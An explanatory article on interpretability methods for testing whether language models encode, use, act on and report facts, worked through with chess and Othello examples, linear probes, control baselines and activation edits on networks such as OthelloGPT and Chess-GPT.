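# Whether language models act on the facts they internally represent

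## What it means to encode, use, act on and report a fact

A language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts how it continues. To make its prediction, it computes long lists of numbers, from which researchers can often recover facts, such as which piece stands on which square of a chessboard or whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The model's answer does not always agree with the recovered fact, and researchers study where these disagreements come from. This matters for testing AI systems because a wrong answer can come from a model that lacks the relevant information or from one that has it but does not use it.

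The shortest possible chess game ending in checkmate is a compact example. It lasts two moves a side. White moves a pawn to f3 (the letter gives the column, the number the row), Black moves a pawn to e5, White moves a second pawn to g4, and Black moves the queen to h4. The queen now attacks the white king along a diagonal that White's pawn moves left open. White's own pieces fill every square next to the king except one, and the queen covers that one too. White can't capture the queen or block its attack, so this is checkmate. Chess players write the game as 1.f3 e5 2.g4 Qh4#, where Q stands for the queen and the hash sign for checkmate.

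Just before the last move of that game, with Black to play, the proposition "Qh4 is checkmate" is true. We can ask separately whether a model encodes this fact, uses it, acts on it and reports it.

A model *encodes* the proposition that Qh4 is mate if a simple classifier can read it from the network's internal numbers, on positions the classifier did not see in training. The model *uses* the proposition if changing the encoding changes the output as the changed fact would require. For example, if the internal numbers are changed to what they would be if Qh4 were not mate, the model's score for Qh4 should drop. The model *acts on* the proposition if it plays Qh4. It *reports* the proposition if it states, unprompted or when asked, that Qh4 is mate.

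A model can encode a fact but fail to use it, act on it or report it. Suppose a classifier applied to the middle of a network outputs "mate", and a researcher edits the activations until it outputs "no mate". If the network's score for Qh4 doesn't change, the network encodes the fact without using it, and may have chosen Qh4 only because it favours queen moves that give check. A network trained to predict beginners' moves might encode the mate but play a knight move, since beginners often overlook mates. An edit might even show that the encoded mate raises the probability of Qh4 from 5 to 25 per cent while the knight move stays ahead at 40. That network uses the fact but does not act on it. A chat model might play Qh4 and, when asked what the move achieves, answer that it brings the queen into the game, without reporting the mate.

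### Playing the right move from memory

A model can also play and report a checkmate without encoding that it is one. Chess books have carried this short game since the seventeenth century, and it appears many times in the training data of a model trained on a large part of the internet. Such a model can complete the string of moves as it would complete a proverb, with nothing inside it that distinguishes mate from any other queen move. The memorised string includes the hash sign that marks checkmate, so the model can produce the report from memory too.

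Qh4 is checkmate after 1.f3 e5 2.g4, but it is a blunder after 1.Nf3 e5 2.g4, because the extra letter puts a knight on f3 instead of a pawn, and the knight can take the queen. A model that continues a familiar-looking record will play Qh4 anyway. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar error in tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. When a story resembles the classic test in which a character holds a false belief, models can still give the false-belief answer even though the character's belief is true.

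So a real test needs positions that the model has not seen in training. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, used positions from 51 to 100 moves into a game and made sure that none of the move sequences leading to them appeared in the training data. This is hard to ensure for models trained on web text. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, point to evidence that GPT-4's training data contained solutions to programming-contest problems, and that the model did much worse on problems from the same contest that were not in the data. They add that performance can mislead about competence in both directions, because a model may fail despite having an ability or succeed without it.

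Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue from a range of studies that memorised fragments and shallow rules of thumb coexist with richer mechanisms in the same model. So a network could compute the mate in most positions but retrieve it from memory in this one.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Toshniwal and colleagues gave their chess model a vocabulary of only 77 tokens, 64 of them the names of the squares, so a bishop's move from f1 to b5 is the token f1 followed by b5. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists, called *activations*, through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds something to the list it receives, and the running total that passes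 from layer to layer is called the residual stream. The chess model has 12 layers and 768 numbers per token, and large models have many more of both.

After the last layer, the network computes an output score for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's score, the more likely it is to come next. When the question is "Is Qh4 checkmate?", only the scores for YES and NO matter much, and the *answer margin* is the YES score minus the NO score. A positive margin means the model answers YES.

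### Probes, and how to score them

A *probe* is the simple classifier in the definition of encoding. To build one, researchers run the network on many inputs with known labels, save the activations at a chosen layer, and fit a weight for each activation. The probe's score for activations *a* is *w* · *a* + *b*, a weighted sum plus a constant. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) fits one probe for each of the 64 squares. Each probe classifies its square as empty or as holding one of six kinds of piece in either colour, which makes 13 possible labels.

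The probe is deliberately simple because a powerful classifier could work out the board itself from traces of the move list in the network's activations, so its success wouldn't show that the network had computed the board. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, and the contents of a square are not a weighted sum of the moves played. If a linear probe reads the board correctly, the network has already turned the moves into a position.

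Researchers usually grade a probe by its *AUC* ("area under the curve"), the chance that the probe scores a random true case above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Here are four positions with Black to move, with an invented score for each.

| Moves so far | Is Qh4 mate? | Probe score | Answer margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.f3 e5 2.g4 | Yes | 0.9 | +5 |
| 1.f4 e6 2.g4 | Yes | 0.4 | +4 |
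| 1.f3 e5 2.h3 | No, a pawn can block on g3 | 0.6 | +3 |
| 1.Nf3 e5 2.g4 | No, the knight takes the queen | 0.1 | +1 |

Pairing each of the two true cases with each of the two false ones gives four pairs. The probe scores the true case higher in three of them and fails only where the true case scores 0.4 and the false one 0.6, so its AUC is 0.75. The answer margin ranks all four pairs correctly, so its AUC is 1. But every margin is positive, so the model answers YES all four times and is right twice, which is 50% accuracy. Subtracting 3.5 from each margin would correct every answer without adding any information about chess. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) finds similar losses in tests of logical inference, where the correct verdict remains present until the last step before the answer.

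A high AUC does not show what the network does with the information. Millière and Buckner offer an analogy. If someone threw block letters into a pond, a good enough instrument could recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports experiments in which probes reliably recovered a linguistic property even from models that could not use it for their task.

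Some researchers therefore define "encode" more strictly. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of questions about cause and effect, also requires the readout to flip on a near-identical input whose correct answer is the opposite. In chess, f3 and Nf3 would be such a pair of inputs. Two control readouts must also stay at chance. These requirements rule out a probe that has only picked up the wording, but they don't test whether the model uses the fact.

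### Edits

To test whether a model uses a fact it encodes, researchers make an *edit*, also called an intervention. They change the activations partway through a run, let the remaining layers finish, and compare the output with that of an unedited run. An edit that pushes the activations along a chosen direction to alter behaviour is called *steering*. Beckmann and Queloz describe a well-known case in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a feature in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and held its activation at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

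That edit shows that the feature can drive the output. The definition of use also requires the output to change in the way the altered fact implies, since a strong enough push in almost any direction will change something. Board games make this stricter check possible. If a pawn is removed from the board that the network encodes and nothing else is altered, the moves that pawn was blocking should become available and the other moves should stay the same. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes a similar "Use Criterion", which the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed as a test of whether a model represents something at all.

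Sometimes the edit has little effect. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a linear readout separates invented entities from real ones with an AUC of 1.000 from the fifth layer on, but pushing the activations along that direction barely changes the model's behavior. Another direction, associated with refusing to answer, does steer the model but is a weak detector. A failed edit is hard to interpret because the model may not use the information, or it may use a second copy that the edit missed.

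### Why board games, and which networks

Every measurement so far needs a correct label. The label for a medical case is an expert's judgement, and experts differ, but a short program can list the legal moves in a chess position and check whether any of them is mate, even if an experimenter has just altered the position. Chess also makes a model's errors easier to interpret. Toshniwal and colleagues give their model a game followed by the token f1, the square where a white bishop stands, and look at the destination it predicts. If it predicts g1, it has probably lost track of what kind of piece is on f1, because a bishop can't move sideways. If it predicts g2, it has probably lost track of the pawn already on that square.

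These experiments use three kinds of network, and a result for one kind does not necessarily hold for the others. One kind is a small language model trained only on the move sequences of games of chess or the simpler board game Othello. Toshniwal and colleagues trained such models on up to 200,000 games. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) continues this work with board probes that read the final layer at the last token of each move, when the move is complete. Anything such a model encodes about the board must be derived from the moves. The model can hardly report facts except through symbols such as the hash sign for checkmate, if the notation includes them.

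Specialised chess networks such as Leela and Maia-2 are not language models. Maia-2 predicts the moves of human players at a given level. Both networks receive the board as input, so it is unsurprising that they encode where the pieces stand. The interesting facts are consequences of the position, such as a checkmate, which researchers have found encoded in Leela while it plays a different move. These networks don't produce sentences, so they can't report the facts they encode.

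General language models such as GPT or Claude are trained on chess as one subject among thousands. One task in *Beyond Confidence* (2026) gives such models the record of a game and asks for a move that gives immediate checkmate. Its sample game runs to White's 37th move. All four questions apply here: whether the model encodes, uses, acts on and reports a fact. The risk that the model is only reciting memorized text is also greatest here.

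### One word, "gap", for several comparisons

Researchers have named the mismatches between these relations, but the names are not synonyms. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measures a "knowing-doing gap" in a game of choosing among buttons with unknown payoffs. The model, Gemma2 27B, wrote out the calculation that identifies the best button and got it right 87 per cent of the time. Even after a correct calculation, it mostly pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. The paper compares what the model reports with how it acts, and does not probe its internal representations.

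*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a "knowledge-action gap" between what a model encodes and what it writes. A probe separates hazardous from harmless medical cases with an AUC of 0.982, while the model's written answers identify 45.1 per cent of the hazards, and the paper puts the difference at 53 percentage points. This subtraction is questionable, because AUC measures how well the probe ranks cases, while the other figure is a detection rate. A probe with an AUC of 0.982 can also flag fewer than half of the hazards if the threshold is strict, as the table of chess positions shows on a small scale.

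Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, also compare encoding with reporting. They planted wrong intermediate results in arithmetic problems. Their probes detected the planted errors with an AUC above 0.98, but the models' stated confidence did not reflect them. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026), by contrast, uses behaviour to measure both sides of a "knowledge-to-action gap". The model picks the right association when asked for it directly but neglects it when it has to make a decision.

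"Belief-action gap" has at least two senses. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a gap between what a model encodes and how it acts. The paper studies a model moving through a maze and calculates how much value its move loses compared with the best move if the model were at the position that probes decode. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) uses the term for gaps between a model's actions and either the beliefs that probes decode or the beliefs that the model states. It finds both gaps, and the evidence from stated beliefs holds even if the probes misread the network.

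## Testing whether the fact is encoded

Researchers test whether a network encodes that Qh4 is checkmate by using thousands of positions, because some classifier will fit the activations from any single position. They define the proposition precisely enough for a program to label it true or false in each position, then train a probe on some of the positions and score it on the rest. Finally, they repeat the procedure without a key component, such as the network's training or the correct labels, and measure how much the score drops.

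### Choosing the label

A researcher who probes for checkmate can label a concept, a position or a move. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) labels concepts, though it studies a specialised chess network rather than a language model. Its method looks for a direction *v* in the network's activations *r* such that *v* · *r* is higher for positions that contain the concept than for positions that don't. For checkmate, the two groups might be positions with and without a mating attack. The direction could track exposed kings, or queens close to kings. It could then indicate that White is in danger before Qh4 without carrying any information about that move.

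The proposition "this position is checkmate" needs an exact label, so the program tests whether the side to move is in check and has no legal move. The label is false after 1.f3 e5 2.g4 and becomes true after 2...Qh4.

The label for the proposition "Qh4 gives checkmate" depends on both the position and the move. The program plays the move on a copy of the board and checks whether the result is checkmate. After 1.f3 e5 2.g4, Qh4 gets the label "true" and Black's 29 other legal moves get the label "false".

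A probe that recognises mate on the finished board does not show that the network predicted the mate before it was played. Registering mate once it has happened helps a language model predict the hash sign or, in notation without one, the end of the game, and this requires no looking ahead. The reverse inference also fails. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), another study of a specialised chess network, describes a feature that activates on the square where an enemy queen threatens to give mate. A network could mark h4 in this way without representing the resulting position as mate.

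Othello shows the same difference between labels. A move is legal only if the new disc traps a line of the opponent's discs. Some probes on OthelloGPT, a language model trained only on sequences of Othello moves, read what stands on each square. Working out from this whether a move is legal still requires the trapping rule, so a board probe can't show whether the network has applied that rule. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, later trained probes on the same model that separate legal moves from illegal ones and sort the illegal moves by the rule they break.

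If the positions without checkmate are all ordinary middlegame positions, a probe for checkmate can score well just by detecting check, or by detecting that the game is over. Including positions where the side to move is in check but has a legal move rules out the first shortcut. Stalemates, where the side to move has no legal move but is not in check, rule out the second. If the notation marks mate with a hash sign, the researcher also has to save activations from before the hash, or the probe will only recover a symbol from the text.

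### Asking the model where the pieces are

To test whether their chess model tracked the board, Toshniwal and colleagues prompted it with the starting square of the next move, as in the example of the bishop on f1, instead of training a probe. The destination it predicted was legal 97.7 per cent of the time after training on 200,000 games, and 74.0 per cent after training on 15,000. When they instead chose a piece that could have moved but that the player did not move, the figure for the larger training set fell to 91.9 per cent.

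They also trained a version of the model on games in which a letter for the piece type appeared before some of the moves. Adding the letter N after a game then prompts the model to name a square where a knight stands. The model named a correct square every time for the type of piece that the player moved next, and 99.6 per cent of the time for other types.

Guessing would rarely produce results this good. But the test uses only the model's output, so it can't show whether a model that names a wrong square still encodes the right one. Researchers have to look at the activations to find that out.

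### The board inside Chess-GPT

Adam Karvonen did this in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, with a model called Chess-GPT. One version has 8 layers and 25 million parameters (adjustable weights), and the other has 16 layers and 50 million. Both learned only to predict the next character in the text of 16 million games that people had played on the website Lichess. Nobody gave them a board or the rules. The larger version makes legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time. Karvonen checked 100 of its games, and by the tenth turn each one differed from every game in the training data.

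The probe for square *i* at layer *l* is

P = softmax(A · W)

where A is the list of 512 activations at that layer and W is a table of weights with 512 rows and 13 columns. The multiplication gives 13 scores, one for each thing the square might hold. Softmax turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total, and the most probable label is the probe's reading. At each layer, Karvonen trained one set of 64 probes for White's moves and another for Black's, because earlier work on Othello had found that a model encodes discs as "mine" and "theirs" and not as black and white. The probes learned from 10,000 games, and Karvonen tested them on another 10,000. The network had seen none of these games in training.

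The best probes classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly in the larger model, at layer 12 of 16, and 99.1 per cent in the smaller one, at layer 6 of 8. The larger model took twice as many layers to reach a slightly more accurate representation of the board, rather than working out the board as early as it could and using the remaining layers to choose a move.

Karvonen also probed for the players' skill, which the rules of chess don't determine. The probe had to distinguish players with an Elo rating below 1550 from those rated above 2050. It was right 90.5 per cent of the time, compared with 69.3 per cent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. Accuracy peaked at the final layer, where Karvonen suggests the estimate of skill influences the choice of move.

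When Karvonen ran the skill probe on 4,000 games that opened with random moves, it classified the players as weak in 99.4 per cent of them. So the probe probably measures how good the moves have been so far. Karvonen trained it on labels for player rating, but the network may encode something that only correlates with rating.

### From squares to whole boards

Karvonen first reported that the board probes read 99.2 per cent of squares correctly. A reader rightly objected that the probes could still be getting only about half of all positions entirely right. An error rate of 0.8 per cent on 64 squares means an average of about 0.51 wrong squares per board, so if every faulty board had exactly one wrong square, only 49 per cent of boards would be entirely right. If errors were independent, the share would be 0.992^64, or about 60 per cent. It would be higher if errors clustered on a few boards,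 and some clustering is likely because a piece that the probe puts on the wrong square usually produces two errors. At the later figure of 99.6 per cent of squares, 77 per cent of boards would be entirely right if errors were independent.

Checkmate depends on several squares. For Qh4 to be mate, Black's queen must be on h4 and White's king on e1, with g3 and f2 empty, White's pieces on d1, d2, e2 and f1, and no knight on f3. If errors are independent, a probe that is right on 99.2 per cent of squares gets all nine right about 93 per cent of the time. The real figure could be lower, because the average includes many squares that are easy to read, such as corners where a rook has never moved. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) gives the extreme case of a board that is correct except for a missing king, which scores above 98 per cent although no legal game can produce it.

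*Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) trained networks to output the full state of the game after every move, as 75 separate labels that include castling rights and move counters. A position counts as correct only if every label is right. The largest networks, with around 40 million parameters, got between 99.95 and 99.99 per cent of positions from human games right. Unlike Chess-GPT, these networks learned from the correct board at every move, so the result doesn't carry over to Chess-GPT, but it does show that whole-board accuracy is a realistic standard for networks of this size.

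Probes recovered the board less accurately from a different chess model than from Karvonen's. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) trained a 12-layer network on 94 million games and probed every layer. Their linear probes classified 82 per cent of squares correctly after the first layer, 90 per cent after the third, 95 per cent from the sixth to the eighth, and 93 or 94 per cent after that. At 95 per cent per square, independent errors would leave only about 4 per cent of whole boards correct, yet the network makes legal moves 99.9 per cent of the time. Either the errors cluster heavily on some boards or the network has information about the board that these probes miss.

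The readout method affects the result too. Davis and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn without labels to rewrite activations as a small number of active features. Probes on those features reached at most 88 per cent.

The same study compared activations for identical positions that players had reached by different move orders. The similarity of these activations, measured relative to unrelated positions and with a maximum of 1, rose from 0.24 after the first layer to 0.70 after the last. A network that computes the position should produce this pattern, but one that only kept a list of moves would also show some of this similarity, because two routes to the same position usually consist of much the same moves in a different order.

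### Comparing the probe with an untrained network

The simplest control is a copy of the network with random weights. A probe on the untrained 16-layer Chess-GPT classified 74.7 per cent of squares correctly, compared with 99.6 per cent for the trained network. At least half the board is always empty, and random layers scramble the moves without erasing them. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) notes more generally that probes can recover a good deal from random features. Without randomising any weights, Davis and colleagues got 78 per cent from a probe on the activations that enter the first layer, which hold only the latest token and its position in the sequence.

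The gap between the trained and untrained networks is wider for pieces than for empty squares. Karvonen reports F1 scores, which combine how often a probe is right when it names a piece with what share of those pieces it finds. The score for the opponent's bishops is 0.996 in the trained network and 0.480 in the untrained one, while the scores for empty squares are 0.997 and 0.818. This control shows that some of the probe's accuracy comes from what the network learned in training, not just from the network's design and the probe itself.

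### Scrambling the labels

A probe with many weights can also memorise its training labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this by training a second probe on arbitrary labels. They give each distinct word a random tag that stays the same throughout, and a chess version could do this for each move. A probe can solve such a task only by memorising, so they subtract the score on the arbitrary labels from the score on the real ones and call the difference *selectivity*. They found that two layers of a language model with almost the same accuracy on parts of speech could differ widely in selectivity.

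*Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran an arbitrary-label task on a network with random weights, and accuracy dropped substantially. Selectivity therefore depends on the network's activations as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise.

Shuffled controls have a worse problem with a fact like checkmate, which is rare in the first few moves of a game and becomes more common later. Shuffling the mate labels across all positions also removes their link with the move number, so a probe that reads only the move number will beat its shuffled control and look selective. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the network encodes the property, but in this case high selectivity could reflect only the move number.

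*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) avoids this problem by shuffling labels only among states at the same point in the sequence, so that each point keeps its success rate. On two language models, all 50 real probes beat this control, by 0.26 to 0.28 AUC on average. The equivalent for checkmate is to shuffle labels only among positions with the same move number. *Refit the Probe* (2026) preserves the pattern by moving whole sequences of labels from one input to another. In its small networks that track whether a count is odd or even, the control probes stay at 50 per cent and the real ones reach at least 99.97 per cent.

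### Baselines that never see the network

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tests how well a classifier does with simple facts about the input and no activations. For Othello, Garg gave such classifiers more and more information about the moves but never let them simulate the discs changing colour. Guessing the most common label gets 46 per cent of squares right.

| Available information | Squares correct |
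|---|---|
| Move number and location of the square | 62% |
| The above, plus the last few moves | 66% |
| The above, plus who last placed a disc on the square and when | 80% |
| Activations, linear probe for black, white or empty | 74% |
| Activations, linear probe for mine, theirs or empty | 99% |

The black-and-white probe is less accurate than a baseline that records who placed each disc, so its 74 per cent accuracy is no evidence that the network computes colour changes. The mine-and-theirs probe does provide evidence of this, because it closes 92 per cent of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy. Garg calculates this share as (probe − baseline) / (1 − baseline). For checkmate, a fair baseline would use the move number, the last few moves and any check signs in the notation.

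### Rare events and unfamiliar positions

Few legal moves give checkmate. If one in a thousand does, a probe that always answers "no" is 99.9 per cent accurate. A probe that catches 95 per cent of mating moves and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others has an excellent AUC, but fewer than one in eleven of the moves it flags are mates. Reports on probes for rare events therefore need to give precision (the share of flagged cases that are true) and recall (the share of true cases that the probe flags). *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* gives both for its features. One feature marks the starting square of the network's preferred move with a precision of 88.0 per cent and a recall of 1.7 per cent, so it is usually right when active but misses nearly all the squares it should mark.

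Test positions should also come from different games than the training positions. Consecutive positions in a game usually differ on only two squares, so a random split would put near-copies in both the training and test sets. A harder test holds out one kind of position entirely. For example, a researcher could train a probe on checkmates by queens and rooks and test it on checkmates by knights.

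A probe that predicts whether statements are true may be detecting something other than truth. Garg rescored published probes that predict whether a statement is true from the internal activations of the language model Llama-2. In a set of statements that one number is larger than another, the wording alone predicts the truth with 99 per cent accuracy. Probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements still reached 97 per cent on statements about Spanish vocabulary, where a baseline using only the wording did no better than chance. But on the 13-billion-parameter model, a probe trained only on "larger than" statements was right 7 per cent of the time on "smaller than" statements. A probe would fail in this way if it had learned to detect whether the first number is bigger.

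A mate probe may fail on unfamiliar positions, such as those from random games, because the network itself represents the board incorrectly. Walker and Lyons gave their networks random legal games of the same length as the human ones, and exact accuracy for the largest networks fell to between 96.6 and 99.0 per cent. In longer random games, one of these networks got only 61 per cent of positions right.

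A failed probe is weak evidence that a model does not encode a fact. *Excess Separability* (2026) explains in its review of probing that failure shows only that the property is not linearly readable at the chosen layer and token. It may be readable at another layer or token, or with a more flexible classifier.

### When the probe does the last step

A mate probe could pass every one of these controls even if the network never computed that the position is mate. The network might separately encode whether the king is in check, *c*, and whether the side to move has no legal move, *n*, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A linear probe can then compute *c* + *n* − 1.5, which is +0.5 for checkmate, where both are true, and −0.5 for a stalemate or for a check with an escape. The probe would classify every position correctly, even though only the probe combines the two facts.

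More flexible probes can do more of the computation themselves. On the black-and-white labels in Othello, the linear probe reached 74 per cent and Garg's nonlinear probe reached 89. This is probably because the network encodes discs as "mine" or "theirs", and the nonlinear probe works out their colour by combining this with whose turn it is.

A probe can score well even if no later layer uses the information, so Davis and colleagues then edited the encoded board to see whether the network's moves would change.

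## Testing whether the model uses the encoded board

To test whether a network uses the board it encodes, researchers change the encoded board and check whether the network's predicted moves change. They give the network a list of moves that leads to a position, B, then edit its activations so that a probe reads a slightly different position, B′. The input still contains the moves that lead to B. If the network predicts moves from the encoded board, its predictions should now be legal on B′. If it predicts them from the list of moves, and the encoded board is only a by-product, its predictions should still be legal on B.

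Suppose a row on an Othello board has an empty square, then an opponent's disc, then one of the player's own. The player can place a disc on the empty square because that traps the opponent's disc. If the researcher changes the middle disc to the player's own, the move becomes illegal unless it also traps discs along another line. A program can list every legal move on the edited board B′ and count the network's errors against that list.

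### The first edits to OthelloGPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained OthelloGPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, the 8-layer network's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained copy. To check that the network had not memorised games, they chose one of the four possible first moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was only 0.02 per cent.

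The researchers trained linear probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. These probes were wrong on more than 20 per cent of squares at every layer of the network, only slightly better than on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer, which can compute more than a weighted sum, were wrong on as few as 1.7 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent on the untrained network. The researchers concluded that the network encodes the board in a nonlinear form.

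They therefore couldn't edit the board by adding a fixed vector, and used gradient descent instead:

x′ = x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′) / ∂x

Here *x* is the list of activations, *p(x)* is the board the probe decodes from them, *L* measures how far that board is from B′, and α sets the step size. Training a probe adjusts its weights to fit the board, whereas this edit keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the activations until the probe's output matches B′.

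Editing one layer was not enough. In one example, the researchers flipped a disc's encoded colour at the fifth layer, but at the sixth the probe detected the old colour again, because later layers still used information that the edit had not changed. So they repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth to the eighth.

The researchers tested the method on 1,000 boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it can't. For an edited board B′ with N legal moves, they took the network's N highest-scoring moves, then counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves left out. Each illegal move displaces a legal one, so it counts as two errors. On the reachable boards, editing the network's encoded board reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12, or about one illegal move in every 17 positions. On the unreachable boards, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Memorizing games can't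 explain the result on the unreachable boards, since no game in the training data could have led to those positions.

Li and colleagues also edited one square at a time and measured how much each edit lowered the probability of the move the network rated most likely. The squares with the largest effect were almost always the ones that made the move legal. When a move trapped discs along two lines, the network still predicted it after one line was edited, as it should, because the other line still made the move legal.

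### Mine, yours and empty

A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the same network does encode the board linearly, but by whose disc is on each square rather than by its colour. To predict a legal move, the network must distinguish the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's, and that player changes every turn. Linear probes for colour had failed because they can't combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is. When the researchers relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", the best linear probe classified 99.6 per cent of them correctly.

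This made the edit much simpler:

x′ = x + α · d

where *d* is the probe's direction for the new content of the square and α is the strength of the push. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, they added the "mine" direction for that square at every layer. To erase a disc, they added the "empty" direction.

| Edit to OthelloGPT | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
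| Li and colleagues: flip a disc, reachable board | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues: flip a disc, unreachable board | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues: flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues: erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Adding one vector worked as well as gradient descent, which supports the claim that the network itself uses the board information encoded along these directions. The network also encodes, along other directions, which discs the last move flipped. Subtracting the direction for one flipped disc reduced errors from 1.69 to 0.49, a clear but less complete effect.

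Later studies extended the finding to other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that all of them encode the board, though they showed this by reading the board, not by editing it. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained each network on two versions of the game with different rules. Editing the board in one version worked almost as well with a probe trained on the other version as with that version's own probe, so the two games appear to share one encoding.

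### Removing a chess piece

OthelloGPT learned from random games. According to Karvonen, the same methods had worked poorly on an Othello network trained on human games, possibly because it had too few games to learn from. Chess-GPT, whose board probes are over 99 per cent accurate, was a better test of the methods because it learned from 16 million human games.

For each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen found a piece that Chess-GPT was about to move and subtracted the direction for that piece on its square, for example "my pawn on c2", from the network's activations. The edited network then produced five moves for each position. In the 16-layer version, 92.0 per cent of these moves were legal on the board without the piece, compared with 40.5 per cent without the edit. In the 8-layer version, the edit raised the share of legal moves from 41.0 to 90.4 per cent.

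This test is easier to pass than the Othello one. Most moves by other pieces are legal whether or not the pawn stands on c2, so an edit could score well just by stopping the network from moving that pawn. The edit seems to have done more than that, because only 85.4 per cent of the edited 16-layer network's moves were legal on the original board. At least 6.6 per cent of its moves (92.0 minus 85.4) must therefore have been legal only because the piece was gone, as when a queen moves to the square the pawn had occupied. The unedited network made illegal moves 0.1 per cent of the time.

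Davis and colleagues ran a similar test on their 12-layer chess network, making nearly 500,000 edits. In each edit, they removed the piece the network was about to move, then measured how much of its probability the network gave to moves that were legal on the edited board. The average was 88.8 per cent when they used directions from linear probes and about 41 per cent when they used directions from their sparse autoencoders.

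These figures of 88 and 41 per cent, which the paper calls success rates, are average shares of probability, not the proportion of edits that worked. The unedited network also scored 41.0 per cent, because its second and third choices usually remain legal when the piece its first choice would move is removed. So the autoencoder edits did almost nothing. Davis and colleagues think this is because an autoencoder learns whatever features make activations easy to reconstruct, and these need not correspond to pieces and squares.

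They also give an example in which several squares change at once. After 1.e4 d5, the network gave 75.8 per cent of its probability to capturing the black pawn on d5. They edited the encoded board to the position after 1.e4 e5, where White's e-pawn is blocked. The network then gave the e-pawn almost no probability and put 76 per cent on moving the d-pawn. That is legal, but its training games would suggest moving a knight to f3, as human players usually do here.

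### Attacking the probe to cause illegal moves

If a network relies on its encoded board, errors in that board should lead to illegal moves. András Balogh and Márk Jelasity tested this in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* by having an attacking program play White against 24 chess language models, without editing the models' activations. The program made only legal moves and won if the model replied with an illegal move or wrongly predicted that the game was over.

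The most direct attack chose the legal move that led the model to give the highest probability to an illegal reply. Another, the probe attack, chose the move that made the board probe's reading as wrong as possible. For comparison, a third program played random legal moves. Against a model trained on 10 million random games, the direct attack succeeded 97.2 per cent of the time, random moves 67.3 per cent and the probe attack 54.1 per cent. The probe attack did worse than random moves against all 12 models trained on random games, even though it made the probes misread the board more often than they did in ordinary games.

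The results are less one-sided when only illegal moves are counted. The probe attack succeeded against that model 13.4 per cent of the time, compared with 9.3 per cent for random moves, and it beat random moves against 11 of the 12 models. The direct attack succeeded 44.5 per cent of the time, so misleading the probe was still a poor way to cause illegal moves, but the probe's errors and the model's illegal moves are somewhat related.

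Balogh and Jelasity then compared two gradients at the final layer, one for the probe's error in reading the board and one for the model's error in predicting the next token. Each gradient is the direction in which a small change to the activations increases that error fastest. If the model's prediction depended on the board that the probe reads there, the two directions should be similar. They compared the directions by cosine distance, which is 0 for identical directions and 1 for perpendicular ones. The averages for the 24 models were between 0.966 and 1.000. Two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so the gradients for the probe and the model's output were about as different as those of two unrelated readouts.

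Their third measurement looked at the illegal moves that the probe attack had caused. If an error in the encoded board had caused such a move, the move should be legal on the board that the probe reads. For the standard model trained on 16 million human games, this was true of only 19.3 per cent of the illegal moves. In the rest, the probed board ruled out the move that the model chose. (The paper's caption and main text define this ratio in opposite ways. Only the caption's definition, which gives the figure above, fits the paper's conclusion.)

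Training some models to report the board at the final layer as well as predict moves also did little to protect them from the direct attack. On 10 million random games, this raised the share of squares the probe read correctly from 95.5 to 100.0 per cent, but the attack still succeeded 97.6 per cent of the time. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their models the board that probes extract has no causal role in predicting the next token.

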